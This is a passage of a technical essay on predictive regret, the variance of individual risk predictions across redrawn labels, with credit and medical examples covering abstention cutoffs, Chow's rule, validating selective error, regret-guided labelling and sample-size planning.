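The near-perfect match in the simulations does not show whether the double counting happened. Double counting would have made the sum too high by about 7% for the Taiwanese data, 8% for bank marketing and 14% for home-equity loans, and errors that small are easy to miss on a scatter plot. The simulations may also have used the correct definition, in which case the sum should match.

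Algorithm 2, Cavus's procedure for estimating structural regret in practice, measures something broader than regret because it grows each new tree on resampled rows, keeping each row's features and label together.

Resampling rows can also exaggerate instability, because a typical resample leaves out over a third of the original rows. In the logistic regression that Zhao and Candès studied, resampling rows overstated a coefficient's standard deviation by 28%, and redrawing labels overstated it by 16%. Cavus does not make clear whether the figures in the table came from Algorithm 2 or from redrawn labels.

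### Leaves chosen with the same labels

The formula for leaf regret, p(1 − p)/n, applies to leaves chosen without using the labels, but the algorithm that fits a tree uses the labels to search for groups with unusually high or low default rates.

For example, suppose 320 applicants all have a true default risk of 20%, and a tree can split off any one of 20 separate groups of 16. The tree picks the group with the most defaults. In about four out of five random draws of the labels, that group has at least six defaults, so its predicted risk is at least 37.5%. With new labels, the tree would probably pick another group, and the prediction for the original 16 would fall towards 20%. The formula for a fixed leaf leaves out this drop.

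Neufeld and colleagues measured how badly such formulas can fail for trees that predict a numerical outcome. They calculated ordinary 90% confidence intervals for the average outcome in a region chosen by the tree. When the features had no relation to the outcome, only 36% of the intervals contained the true average. With a medium signal 89% did, and with a strong signal 91%. When the pattern is strong, the tree finds nearly the same regions whatever the noise, so treating them as fixed does little harm. A lender therefore has more reason to trust leaf regret when retrained trees keep making the same splits.

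*Tree-Values* (Neufeld, Gao and Witten, 2021) corrects the confidence intervals to account for the data having determined the tree. The corrected intervals describe the uncertainty about the average in a leaf of the existing tree. They do not show how an applicant's prediction would change if new labels produced a different tree.

The leaf formula also assumes that everyone in a leaf has the same risk. If half the people in a 16-person leaf have a risk of 10% and the other half have a risk of 30%, the formula gives a variance of 0.16/16 = 0.01. The correct variance with those people held fixed is 0.15/16, or about 0.0094. This error makes leaf regret slightly too high.

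A lender does not need the split to estimate a tree's total regret, because it can regrow the whole tree on each set of redrawn labels. The split still helps the lender decide how to make the tree more stable. If most of the variation comes from changes in structure, Cavus recommends pruning the tree, regularizing it more strongly or averaging several trees, rather than only enlarging the leaves.

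### Checks on a lender's own data

A lender can repeat George and colleagues' experiment on its own records. It would fit a plausible model, treat that model's probabilities as the truth, and calculate everyone's true regret by redrawing labels and refitting the model it actually uses. Then it would draw perhaps 20 sets of labels and estimate regret from each one. With 100 redraws per estimate, this takes 2,000 refits, plus those needed for the true regret.

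The most useful result is how often the estimate would mislead the lender about a particular person. If the lender plans to act when regret exceeds 0.005, it should count how many of the 20 estimates fall below 0.005 for people whose true regret is above it, and do this separately for rare categories. Counting the people and positive outcomes in each category needs no simulation and will show which categories to check first.

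The accuracy of the estimates depends on the model that the lender treats as the truth. *Simulation study to evaluate when Plasmode simulation is superior to parametric simulation* found that, in linear regression, simulated estimates of error were affected by assuming the wrong amount of noise but not by assuming the wrong coefficients. For yes-or-no outcomes, the noise in a label is p(1 − p), so if the assumed risks are wrong, the noise is usually wrong too. The lender should therefore run the test with at least two different models as the truth, such as a logistic regression and a set of averaged trees. If the estimates are accurate under only one of them, their accuracy depends on an assumption that the lender may not be able to check.

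For logistic regression, comparing Q with Algorithm 1 is a quick way to spot a model with too many features for its data. In the example from Zhao and Candès, the standard large-sample theory, which Q also relies on, underestimated the coefficient's standard deviation by 14%, while redrawing labels overestimated it. For predicted probabilities, both methods might err in the same direction, but a large gap between them means at least one is wrong.

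Many lenders and hospitals also use the data to choose which features to include. Every refit should redo this selection and any other step that used the labels. Riley and Collins (2023) recommend repeating the full model-building process on perhaps 1,000 resamples of the data in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*. They then plot each person's new predictions against the original one and calculate the average absolute difference. These checks also measure more than regret, but they are easy to run and do not require the original model's probabilities to be right.

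Such checks have to be done on individual predictions, because the average prediction becomes stable at much smaller sample sizes. Riley and Collins simulated a population with an overall risk of 50% and built 1,000 models, each from a new sample of 100 people. The average predicted risk was between 42% and 58% for 95% of the models, but predictions for one person with a true risk of about 50% ranged from 14% to 85%. With 5,000 people in each sample, the average varied only from 49% to 51%, while predictions for a person with a true risk of 50% were still off by up to about 10 percentage points.

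Even an accurate estimate of regret covers only one training procedure, so the lender should also try other types of model. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) describes 59,400 models for diagnosing ovarian cancer, all used to predict risks for the same 100 patients. Larger training samples considerably reduced the variation in predictions due to limited data, but the variation due to modelling choices remained large, as did the variation due to differences in how hospitals measure things and which patients they see.

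A lender with plenty of data could therefore find that an applicant's regret is low under every model it tries, even though the models predict different risks. If a logistic regression predicts 15% and a random forest 27%, each with a standard deviation of 2 points, redrawing the labels would rarely eliminate the difference. The lender would need some other reason to prefer one prediction, such as better calibration among similar applicants.

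## When should a model abstain because of high regret?

George and colleagues propose an abstention rule in which the lender uses the model's prediction only if an applicant's estimated regret is below a cutoff. The lender can estimate a new applicant's regret from the models already refitted in Algorithm 1, without fitting any new ones.

A lower cutoff means lower coverage, but it doesn't always mean lower selective error. Suppose a lender has 1,000 new applicants in three groups, and the model predicts whichever outcome looks more likely:

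| Group | New applicants | Training members | True risk | Expected errors | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, many records | 600 | 2,000 | 5% | 30 | 0.00002 |
| Even odds, many records | 200 | 2,000 | 50% | 100 | 0.0001 |
| Low risk, few records | 200 | 16 | 10% | 20 | 0.0056 |

If the model predicts for everyone, it is wrong about 150 people, or 15%. With a regret cutoff of 0.001, the lender sends the group with few records to the loan officer. Coverage falls to 80%, and selective error rises to about 16%, because the model was correct for 90% of the people it no longer predicts for. If the lender instead withheld predictions for the group with even odds, coverage would also be 80%, but selective error would be about 6%.

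### Chow's rule

The standard way to find cases like the group with even odds is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow analysed in 1970. The model abstains when the expected loss from an error exceeds the loss from abstaining. If every error has a loss of 1 and every abstention has a loss of c, the model abstains when its chance of being wrong is above c. Balsubramani (2016), in *Learning to Abstain from Binary Prediction*, therefore describes c as the largest chance of error the user will tolerate. With c at 0.3, the model abstains on the group with even odds and predicts for the other two.

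A lender may not know what c should be but know that its loan officers can review 200 of every 1,000 applications. It can then limit the number of abstentions instead of penalizing each one. In the setting Balsubramani studied, both approaches give the same curve of best possible trade-offs between abstentions and errors.

Chow's rule abstains when the chance of error is high, while the regret cutoff abstains when regret is high, so the two disagree when only one of these is high. A well-estimated risk of 50% has a high chance of error but low regret, and the reverse is true of a poorly estimated 90% chance of repayment.

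Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, derive the best rule for abstaining only where the model lacks data. They use "regret" to mean the model's excess error over an ideal predictor that knows the true probabilities, which differs from predictive regret. Their rule abstains when the expected excess error is above a fixed penalty for abstaining. For squared error, the excess is (p̂ − p\*)². Averaged over label draws, this equals predictive regret plus the squared bias of the predictions, so a cutoff on predictive regret comes close to their rule when the bias is small.

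A lender could also want to limit both kinds of error. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, proved that the best rule is then to predict only when

(1 − λ)A + λE ≤ τ,

where A is the error that even the ideal predictor would make, E is the excess error, τ is a cutoff, and λ lies between 1/2 and 1. At λ = 1/2 the two errors count equally and the result is Chow's rule. At λ = 1 only the excess error counts.

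With squared error, A is p(1 − p) in the lender's groups, and the average of E is p(1 − p)/n. Average regret is therefore only 1/n of the unavoidable error. Even with 16 records, it adds 6% to the total. This rule would rank the group with few records as riskier than the group with even odds only if it weighted regret about 29 times as heavily as unavoidable error.

Regret is therefore a poor guide for a lender that wants fewer wrong predictions. A regret cutoff makes sense when the lender has another reason to avoid predictions based on little data. For example, it may think an applicant deserves a closer look if the result depends on how 16 earlier borrowers' loans happened to turn out, even if the prediction is probably right.

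### Would new labels change the decision?

Most applicants care more about the lender's decision than the exact probability behind it, but regret doesn't depend on the lender's threshold. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk of 25% or more, and both of the original groups have a true risk of 20%. The lender refuses the group of 16 whenever four or more of its training members default, which happens in about 40% of label draws. It refuses the group of 400 only when at least 100 default, which happens in about 1% of draws.

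The lender can estimate these shares by counting how many of its existing refits would reverse its decision. If three of the 16 members defaulted, the predicted risk is 18.75% and the lender approves the applicant, but about 35% of the redrawn label sets would lead to a refusal.

This count is circular in the same way as estimated regret. If only one member defaulted, 1.5% of the redraws would reverse the approval.

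Some reversals also matter more than others, and *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (Manski, 2021) gives a way to weigh them. In its main example, a doctor uses an estimated probability of illness to choose between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively. Aggressive treatment is the better choice when the probability of illness is above a threshold that depends on the harm of treating a healthy patient and the harm of leaving a sick one untreated. The expected loss from relying on the estimate is the chance that it leads to the wrong choice, multiplied by the welfare lost when it does. Manski calls this expected regret, though it measures lost welfare rather than variance.

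For the lender, suppose a repaid loan earns 1 unit and a default costs 3. Approving an applicant with risk p is then worth (1 − p) − 3p = 1 − 4p, which is zero at the 25% threshold. This gives the following losses, in units of the profit on one repaid loan:

| Training members | True risk | Predictive regret | Label draws that lead to refusal | Loss if the decision is wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
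| 16 | 20% | 0.0100 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.080 |
| 400 | 20% | 0.0004 | 1% | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| 16 | 10% | 0.0056 | 7% | 0.60 | 0.041 |
| 16 | 50% | 0.0156 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.011 |
| 400 | 25% | 0.0005 | 52% | 0 | 0 |

The group with a 50% risk has the highest predictive regret, yet nearly every label draw leads to refusal. In the last row, regret is low even though the decision is close to a coin toss. That near-randomness costs the lender nothing, because approval and refusal are worth the same at a risk of exactly 25%. It may still matter to the applicants, who need the loan whether or not the lender profits from it.

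### Allowing for unknown risks

The table uses true risks, which the lender doesn't know. Manski proposes calculating the expected loss for every risk the lender considers possible and taking the largest, which he calls maximum regret. For a group of 16, the expected loss peaks at about 0.09, when the true risk is around 17%. For a group of 400, it peaks at about 0.015, when the true risk is around 23%.

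Suppose a loan officer's review costs 0.05 units and always leads to the decision that the true risk justifies. By this criterion, the review is worth its cost for the group of 16 but not for the group of 400.

These figures depend on the number of records and the threshold, not on which labels the lender observed. If none of the 16 members defaulted, estimated predictive regret would be zero, but maximum regret would still be 0.09. Maximum regret is therefore a useful safeguard where the estimate is least reliable.

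This approach is cautious because the lender would review every group of 16, even one with a true risk of 2% that would almost never face a wrong refusal. If outside knowledge gives the lender good reason to believe that a group's risk is no higher than 10%, the largest expected loss falls to about 0.04, and the review is no longer worth 0.05.

In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) contrasts maximum regret with the maximin criterion, which ranks actions by their worst outcome in absolute terms. A lender who followed maximin would refuse everyone, because a refusal can never lose money. Maximum regret also includes the profit the lender gives up by refusing good borrowers.

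Real applicants rarely fall into neat groups, so the lender must decide which records are similar enough to count. Manski gives an example from emergency medicine, in which a doctor must judge whether a woman with a blood disorder has a critical bleed. The doctor has records of 10 women and 10 men, and believes that the risks for the two sexes differ by at most 10 percentage points. On a welfare scale where a healthy, untreated patient is at 1 and a sick one is at 0, maximum regret is 0.040 if the doctor uses only the women's records and 0.041 if all the records count equally. It falls to 0.030 if each woman's record counts about three times as much as each man's. So a lender with few records for a group can sometimes reduce maximum regret by giving some weight to records of similar applicants, and then has less need to abstain.

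### Experiments with regret cutoffs

George and colleagues tested their cutoff on the breast cancer, bank and sleep apnea datasets, using the same simulated labels as in their tests of the estimates. They fitted an unregularized logistic regression and kept only the people whose regret was below a cutoff. They measured how far the predictions for those people were from the true probabilities, and repeated this for many cutoffs. For comparison, they selected the people whose predictions had the smallest actual errors, which gives the best possible result at each level of coverage but requires knowing the true probabilities.

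Predictions for people with low regret were typically more accurate than predictions for the dataset as a whole. In the bank data, selecting people by regret was close to the best possible, and using estimated regret instead of true regret made almost no difference. Selecting by regret was less effective in the other two datasets, where using estimated regret also made the results somewhat worse and much more variable.

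These results show that regret can find badly estimated probabilities, but not that it can find wrong yes-or-no predictions, because the test counted a well-estimated probability of 50% as almost free of error. A lender therefore can't use these curves to determine selective error in the usual sense, which is the share of predictions that are wrong among the cases where the model doesn't abstain.

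The choice of error measure also favors regret. George and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when a predicted probability is exactly right and grows as the prediction moves away from the true probability. For small errors, the divergence is roughly the squared error divided by 2p(1 − p). Regret is the average squared error when predictions are unbiased, so we should expect the two to be related.

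Regret and divergence don't match perfectly, though. In two groups of 400, one with a risk of 50% and the other with a risk of 5%, the expected divergence is about 1/(2n), or 0.00125, but regret is more than five times higher in the first group. This may partly explain why regret fell short of the best possible. Luck probably also played a part, since regret measures how much a prediction varies on average, not how far off a particular prediction is.

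The test has other limits. George and colleagues evaluated the cutoff on the same people they used to train the model. The fitted model again had the right form, and this time they didn't repeat the test with random forests.

Cavus tested abstention with decision trees on six datasets, most of them about credit. He ranked people by estimated regret, gradually removed those with the highest estimates, and tracked recall, the share of actual positives that the model identifies. In a German credit dataset, recall rose steadily from 92% to 100% as he removed more people.

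This rise is hard to judge because Cavus plots the coverage at which recall reached 100% but does not state the value. Perfect recall is easier to reach by chance when few positives remain. If only 20 remained and the tree identified them all, the true recall could still be as low as 86% at the 95% confidence level.

In several of the other datasets, recall fell sharply towards zero at low coverage. Cavus takes this as a sign of honesty in the model, because the positive predictions were unstable. A simpler possible explanation is that the cutoff removes the leaves where the tree predicts default. For example, if two leaves each have 200 borrowers, with default rates of 2% and 60%, their leaf regrets are about 0.0001 and 0.0012. A cutoff of 0.001 keeps only the first leaf, where the tree predicts that everyone will repay. Recall is then zero, even though 98% of the predictions are right.

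The same effect could raise recall to 100% when most outcomes are positive, because the most stable leaves would then predict a positive for everyone. Recall doesn't account for false alarms, so a higher recall doesn't show whether a model has become more accurate or is just predicting a positive for everyone. A lender who repeats this test should also track false alarms.

Cavus also compared the two parts of regret and found that structural regret was often a better filter than leaf regret. In two of the datasets, it kept recall useful over a wider range of coverage. This fits his earlier finding that most of the variation in a tree's predictions comes from changes in the tree.

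### Is variance better than plain confidence?

Neither George and colleagues nor Cavus compared regret with plain confidence, the probability of the more likely outcome. Confidence is the natural comparison because it needs no refitting. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes it as a traditional baseline for selective prediction, and *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) lists it as a popular method.

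Many systems improve on a single model's confidence score by training several models and averaging their predictions before calculating the confidence. The average varies less than a single model's prediction. But the score is calculated only from the average, so it doesn't measure how widely the models disagree.

When the goal is accuracy, research that compares scores directly tends to favour combining the two sources of error, which are noise in the outcomes and uncertainty due to limited data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) tested rejecting cases by each source separately and by their total, using two standard datasets, one about forest cover and one about poker hands. The total gave the best results, as Chow's rule would suggest.

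The choice of goal can also change which method looks best. Paplhám and colleagues compared 14 ways of estimating uncertainty on data, such as images, that many people had labelled. The multiple labels gave them a reference for the true probabilities. The ranking depended on the task, and some methods near the top on one criterion were near the bottom on another. They conclude that researchers should state which decision an uncertainty estimate is meant to support.

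Some recent methods do abstain based on variance. *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (2026) summarizes the predictions of several models with a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely different values of the class probabilities are. For a yes-or-no outcome, its variance is m(1 − m)/(α + 1), where m is the average prediction and α increases with agreement between the models. This has the same form as p(1 − p)/n, with model agreement replacing the number of records.

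In the same work, 50 separately trained classifiers, each used alone, could rank cases for abstention in substantially different orders. Which applicants go to the loan officer could therefore depend on which of two equally good training runs the lender used. Estimated regret also changes with the labels that the lender happened to observe, so the decision to abstain can be as arbitrary as the prediction it replaces.

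Other methods check whether the models agree on the final answer. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) trains models on resampled data and abstains when they disagree too much about a person. The abstained cases generally have a higher error rate than the rest. That higher error rate doesn't prove that stability itself is useful, though, because models disagree most often about people near the threshold. If the threshold is 50%, those are also the people whose outcomes are hardest to predict, and abstaining on low confidence alone would have caught many of them.

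*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) argues that when equally good models give a person different predictions, the consistency of those predictions depends on both confidence and local stability, which is how little the prediction changes for nearly identical cases. The paper criticizes measures that count only disagreements between final answers, because they discard the information in the probabilities. A lender that counted only reversals would lose the same information. One applicant's predicted risk might move between 24% and 26% and another's between 5% and 60%, yet both could cross the threshold equally often.

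The strictest approach is to predict only when every model that fits the data gives the same answer. Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, explains that this produces no errors if one of the candidate models is always right. But with a million candidate models, the guarantee allows up to 999,999 abstentions, whereas a version that permits one mistake needs at most 2,000. A lender could not use either version as it stands, because no model can always be right about borrowers who each have a 20% chance of default.

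### Setting the cutoff

A regret cutoff has no natural value, so the lender has to choose one based on what it wants to avoid. For example, it could find the regret value above which more than 10% of redrawn label sets would reverse the decision. That value depends on how close the applicant is to the decision threshold, so it may be simpler to set a limit on reversals directly.

The lender should then check the model's errors on held-out cases, whose outcomes it did not use for training or for choosing the cutoff. Suppose it wants to show that selective error is below 2%. If the true error rate were 2%, the chance of seeing no errors in n accepted cases would be 0.98ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 149. So if the lender sees no errors in 149 accepted cases, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2%.

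This is a demanding test. A model with a true error rate of 1% would get through 149 cases without an error only about 22% of the time. Allowing for some errors requires more cases:

| Errors among accepted cases | Accepted cases needed to show an error rate below 2% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 149 |
| 1 | 236 |
| 2 | 313 |

Only accepted cases count, so the test needs more held-out cases when coverage is low. To get 149 accepted cases, the lender needs about 187 held-out cases at 80% coverage and about 745 at 20%.

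Trying several cutoffs on the same cases and keeping the best would make the result look better than it is. The lender can choose the cutoff on one set of cases and test it on another, or it can require higher confidence for each cutoff. With ten candidates, it could require 99.5% confidence for each, which takes 263 accepted cases without an error instead of 149.

The guarantee applies to accepted cases on average, so a small group of them could still have a high error rate. A group that makes up 4% of the accepted cases would contribute about six of the 149. Even if the model made no errors on those six, its true error rate for the group could be as high as 39%. A single cutoff may also cause far more abstentions in some groups than in others. The calculation also assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct and independent of one another, and that future applicants resemble the held-out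 ones.

Many lenders could not meet a 2% target at any cutoff. In the original example, the model predicts that everyone will repay and is wrong about 20% of the people in each group. A more useful check would be whether fewer than 25% of approved applicants default, since lending stops being profitable at that rate. If the actual rate is 20%, the lender needs a little over 200 outcomes from approved applicants to show with 95% confidence that it is below 25%.

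A good result on this test would not show that regret is low, because held-out outcomes from the group of 16 and the group of 400 would look alike.

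## Which additional labels should be collected?

A lender that wants better predictions could wait for the outcomes of new borrowers, recheck its old records, or collect another feature for everyone, but of these, only new outcomes reliably lower predictive regret.

Rechecking an old loan helps only if someone recorded the wrong outcome, because the outcome itself doesn't change. Repeating a label can help when the label records a judgement. If one radiologist in five would call a scan abnormal, a second radiologist's reading is a new draw from the same distribution, so a hospital can lower regret by paying for repeat readings.

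Another feature usually raises regret. *Effective sample size* (2023) gives a convenient way to see this by converting the variance of a prediction into a number of similar people. It asks how many people with identical features would give an average outcome with the same variance. In logistic regression the answer is

n_eff = p(1 − p)/Q = 1/(p(1 − p) x′H⁻¹x),

which is 400 for the lender's large group and 16 for the small one. If we add up 1/n_eff over everyone in the training data, the total always equals the number of weights in the model. Here it is 400 × 1/400 + 16 × 1/16 = 2. Each extra weight adds 1 to this total, so the same records have to support more estimates.

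In *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) show that adding a feature can make individual risk estimates less certain for a group with few patients in the data. They planned a model of acute kidney injury in intensive care, using a dataset in which 72% of patients were White and 2% Asian. Without ethnicity, and with 511 patients, the 95% intervals for individual risks would be 17 percentage points wide on average in both groups. With ethnicity included and 795 patients, the average width would be 13 points for White patients and 35 points for Asian patients.

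A new feature can still be worth collecting when regret is low. If a group has 2,000 records and a 50% risk of default, its regret is already tiny, and more labels will only confirm that risk. A feature that separates the likely defaulters from the rest would make the lender's decisions more accurate.

### Testing regret-guided labelling

George and colleagues tested regret as a guide to data collection on their breast cancer, bank and sleep apnea datasets, again with simulated labels and unregularized logistic regression. They trained the model on half of the training data and treated the other half as a pool of people with known features but unknown labels. They then added labels from the pool, choosing people by true regret, by estimated regret or at random. After each addition, they measured how much worse the predicted probabilities were than those of a model trained on all the labels.

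In the breast cancer data, choosing labels by regret matched the full-data model after three extra labels. In the bank data, it clearly beat random choice. Estimated regret worked about as well as true regret in both datasets. In the apnea data, neither was consistently better than random choice, though there may have been a small benefit.

To make such a difference in the breast cancer data, the three added cases must have been unusual and supplied information that the other labels did not. The public dataset has 569 tumours with 30 measurements each, so half of it contains about 285 cases, and three more would add only about 1%. With fewer than ten cases per weight, an unregularized model may have had some very poorly determined weights, which a few well-chosen cases could fix.

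The gain in the bank data may come from the three rare categories, which together contain 110 people. About half of them would have been in the unlabelled pool of some 20,000, and labelling the people with the highest regret first would reach them early. Random selection would need about 10,000 labels to find half of those in the pool.

These few people can add a lot to the total error because George and colleagues measured it with Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose seven members of the category of 14 have labels, and each has a 10% chance of a positive outcome. In nearly half of label draws, none of the seven is positive, and the model predicts a probability close to zero. If it predicts one in a million, the divergence is about 2,000 times as large as for a prediction of 11%. The category's 14 members could then add as much error as 28,000 people whose predictions are off by one percentage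 point.

George and colleagues do not explain the apnea result. Regret may have been more evenly spread there, leaving less to gain from choosing which labels to collect.

The test compared regret only with random choice, a reasonable minimum that isn't always easy to beat. *A Variance Maximization Criterion for Active Learning* (2017) tested seven active-learning methods for logistic regression against random sampling on 45 datasets. Many of them did worse than random sampling on some datasets, including one that did worse on 11. The comparison included Bootstrap-LV, a 2004 method that closely resembles regret-guided labelling. It refits the model to resampled data and measures the variance of each unlabelled person's predictions, but it uses that variance as a probability of selection, so it doesn't always choose the person with the highest variance first.

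### Highest regret or largest reduction?

A label mainly reduces regret for people who resemble the person it came from. Labeling the person with the highest regret may therefore not lower total regret the most, because that person may resemble hardly anyone else.

For logistic regression, the lender can calculate the benefit before it makes the loan. Let z be the new borrower's features and w = p(1 − p) the variance of their label. Adding them changes H to H + wzz′. The inverse of this new matrix is

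H⁻¹ − w H⁻¹zz′H⁻¹/(1 + w z′H⁻¹z),

which statisticians call a rank-one update. It follows that person i's regret falls by about

pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)² × w(xᵢ′H⁻¹z)²/(1 + w z′H⁻¹z).

The term xᵢ′H⁻¹z measures how much information a label from the new borrower would add about person i. It is zero when the two are in different groups, so labels from one of the lender's two groups add no information about the other. Within a group of n people, the formula reduces to a fall of p(1 − p)/(n(n + 1)) for each label. The formula doesn't include the borrower's outcome, although in practice the outcome will also shift the estimate of p slightly.

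The table adds a third group with only two training members. All three groups have a true risk of 20%, and the lender expects about 10,000 applicants next year.

| Group | Training members | Regret now | Fall in regret from one more label | Applicants next year | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 400 | 0.0004 | 0.000001 | 9,600 | 0.01 |
| Small | 16 | 0.0100 | 0.0006 | 384 | 0.23 |
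| Very rare | 2 | 0.0800 | 0.0267 | 1 | 0.03 |

A rule that picks the group with the highest regret would choose the very rare group, where a label benefits one applicant. A label from the small group would lower total regret about eight times as much as that label, and about 24 times as much as a label from the large group, even though the large group has 25 times as many applicants as the small one.

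The advantage of labeling the small group shrinks as it gets more labels. After 16 more, its regret halves, and each further label lowers regret by only about a quarter as much as the first one did. A lender that requests labels in batches should therefore update H after picking each person, which it can do before the outcomes are known. If it just takes the 50 people with the highest regret, it may get 50 nearly identical applicants.

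### Optimal experimental design

Statisticians faced the same choice long before active learning, in optimal experimental design, which studies where to take measurements when each one is expensive. *A Benchmark and Comparison of Active Learning for Logistic Regression* (2016) describes A-optimality, a criterion that minimizes the average variance of the model's weights, and a related method that minimizes the average variance of predictions over all unlabelled cases. The second is close to minimizing total regret. Another criterion, D-optimality, maximizes the determinant of H, which each new label multiplies by 1 + 1/n_eff. A lender following it one label at a time would always choose the person with the smallest effective sample size.

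Suppose the lender could start again with 416 labels to divide between its large and small groups. To minimize average regret across applicants, it should take labels in proportion to the square root of each group's size, as long as the groups have the same risk. The large group is 25 times as common, so it should get five times as many labels:

| Way of choosing | Large group | Small group | Average regret per applicant | Highest regret |
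|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 400 | 16 | 0.00077 | 0.0100 |
| Lowest average regret | 347 | 69 | 0.00053 | 0.0023 |
| Highest regret first | 208 | 208 | 0.00077 | 0.00077 |

Always labelling the person with the highest regret ends with equal regret for everyone. This greatly helps the small group, but the average applicant is no better off than under random sampling, because the large group loses nearly half its labels. A lender might still prefer this outcome if it thinks every applicant deserves an equally stable prediction. If it wants the lowest average regret, it should use the update formula.

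The highest-regret rule is most wasteful when a dataset contains isolated outliers. A borrower with an unusual combination of features may have very high regret, but that borrower's label may not improve predictions for anyone else. Some outliers are mistakes, such as an income entered with an extra zero, and collecting labels for them makes the model fit the mistake more closely. Weighting each fall in regret by the number of future applicants it affects avoids most of this waste.

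The lender could also miss people who need labels, because it can only use estimated regret. If none of the small group's 16 members defaulted, their estimated regret is zero, so the lender would never collect another label from that group under this rule, and the estimate would never be corrected. The lender can prevent this by choosing some people at random to label, or by setting a minimum number of records for each group.

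### Planning the sample size

Medical researchers often must decide how many patients to recruit before they have a model. For a logistic regression, Riley and colleagues' *A decomposition of Fisher's information* writes H as nI, where n is the number of patients and I is the average information per patient. The variance of a patient's score is then x′I⁻¹x/n. If researchers can guess the mix of patients and the rough form of the model, perhaps from an earlier study, they can calculate how precise each prediction would be at any sample size.

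One example is a model that uses three yes-or-no risk factors to predict whether someone with diabetes will develop a foot ulcer within two years. An older method, which aims for reliable predictions on average, requires 453 patients. With that many, the 95% intervals would be 8 points wide on average, but a patient with a 49% risk would have an interval from 28% to 70%. Narrowing everyone's interval to 10 points or less would take 9,126 patients.

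The larger study may be unnecessary. Doctors might offer preventive treatment at a risk of about 6%, and an interval from 28% to 70% lies entirely above that threshold. Riley and colleagues conclude that 453 patients are probably enough in this case. If the treatment were expensive or had serious side effects, doctors might use a threshold of 20%. Patients with a 13% risk would then be the main concern, and the study would need about 1,224 patients.

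These calculations assume that researchers recruit patients as they come. Choosing whom to follow could save a lot of effort. According to the model's equation, patients with all three risk factors have a 49% risk. They make up about 2% of the total. Estimating their risk with an interval 10 points wide takes at most about 384 of them, even without data from other patients. Researchers would have to check the risk factors of about 18,000 people to find 384, but only those 384 would need two years of follow-up. Selecting patients this way makes sense if the features are already in medical records and the outcomes are expensive to collect. Other groups would still need enough patients of their own.

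Recruiting more patients also helps. In the ovarian cancer experiments from *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, increasing the training set from 400 to 10,000 patients cut the average 95% range of a new patient's predicted risk from 22 percentage points to 4. With a 10% threshold for surgery, the share of models that disagreed with the majority about a patient fell from 6% to 1%.

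*A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2026) replaces the formula with simulation for models other than logistic regression. Researchers specify a plausible true model, generate many datasets of a given size, and train the planned model on each. They can then see how much predictions vary, overall and in subgroups. The results depend on the assumed true model, so Riley and colleagues recommend trying several.

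### Active learning with abstention

A lender that is willing to abstain can also collect fewer labels, because it doesn't have to decide cases where the odds are almost even. Telling whether a group's risk is 49.9% or 50.1% takes about a million labels. If the lender can abstain whenever the risk is between 49% and 51%, it can stop after roughly 10,000, once it knows the risk is in that range.

*Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022) turns this into an algorithm. The algorithm keeps every candidate model that fits the existing labels reasonably well and finds the lowest and highest probabilities these models give for each new case. It collects a label only if the range between them includes 50% and extends beyond the probabilities at which the model would abstain. Otherwise, either the more likely outcome is already clear or abstaining is the best choice, so the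 label would not be worth collecting.

The number of labels Zhu and Nowak's algorithm needs grows only with powers of the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the allowed excess error. Without abstention, the worst-case number grows with 1/ε², so reducing the excess error from 1% to 0.1% may require 100 times as many labels. The same reduction requires a much smaller increase with their algorithm.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

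- One of the candidate models must give the true probability for every case. Zhu and Nowak relax this in an extension.
- An abstention counts as slightly less than the error of a coin toss, such as 0.49 of an error if the abstention range is 49% to 51%. A narrower range needs more labels, in proportion to one over the square of its width.
- The comparison is with the best classifier that never abstains. If the comparison were with the best classifier that can abstain, the savings would disappear, because the algorithm would have to find the exact edge of the abstention range.
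- The algorithm must be able to get the label of any case it asks about.

The last assumption is a problem for a lender, which learns a borrower's outcome only after making a loan and waiting. The lender would also need a version of the algorithm built around its 25% threshold instead of 50%. The algorithm is designed to produce correct decisions, so it may leave some predicted probabilities very imprecise. For example, it would request no more labels for a borrower whose risk is somewhere between 1% and 15%, even if the lender wants to use the exact risk to set an interest rate.

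Zhu and Nowak also identify a problem they call noise-seeking. Some active learning algorithms request a label whenever it is uncertain which outcome is more likely. If many cases have a probability of exactly 50%, these algorithms can use up their whole labelling budget on them, although both predictions are equally good for those cases. Regret-guided labelling is partly protected, because regret in a group falls as its labels accumulate, even if the probability stays at 50%. But p(1 − p) is largest at 50%, so regret-guided labelling still collects more labels from such groups than their effect on decisions justifies.

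### Outcomes seen only for some people

In most active learning experiments, a researcher reveals a label that was already in the dataset. But a lender learns whether someone repays only if it approved their loan, and a hospital may learn whether a tumour was malignant only if it sent the patient for a biopsy. When a model makes these decisions, they determine which labels it can later learn from.

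This can make some mistakes permanent. With its 25% threshold, the lender refuses the whole small group in about 40% of label draws, although their true risk is 20%. It then gets no more labels from them, so the mistake remains. In the other draws, it keeps lending and its estimate improves. The lender therefore corrects only the errors that make the group look too safe. The predicted risk averages 30% across the draws that lead to refusal, so even if the estimate becomes exact in all the others, the long-run average prediction for the group is 24%.

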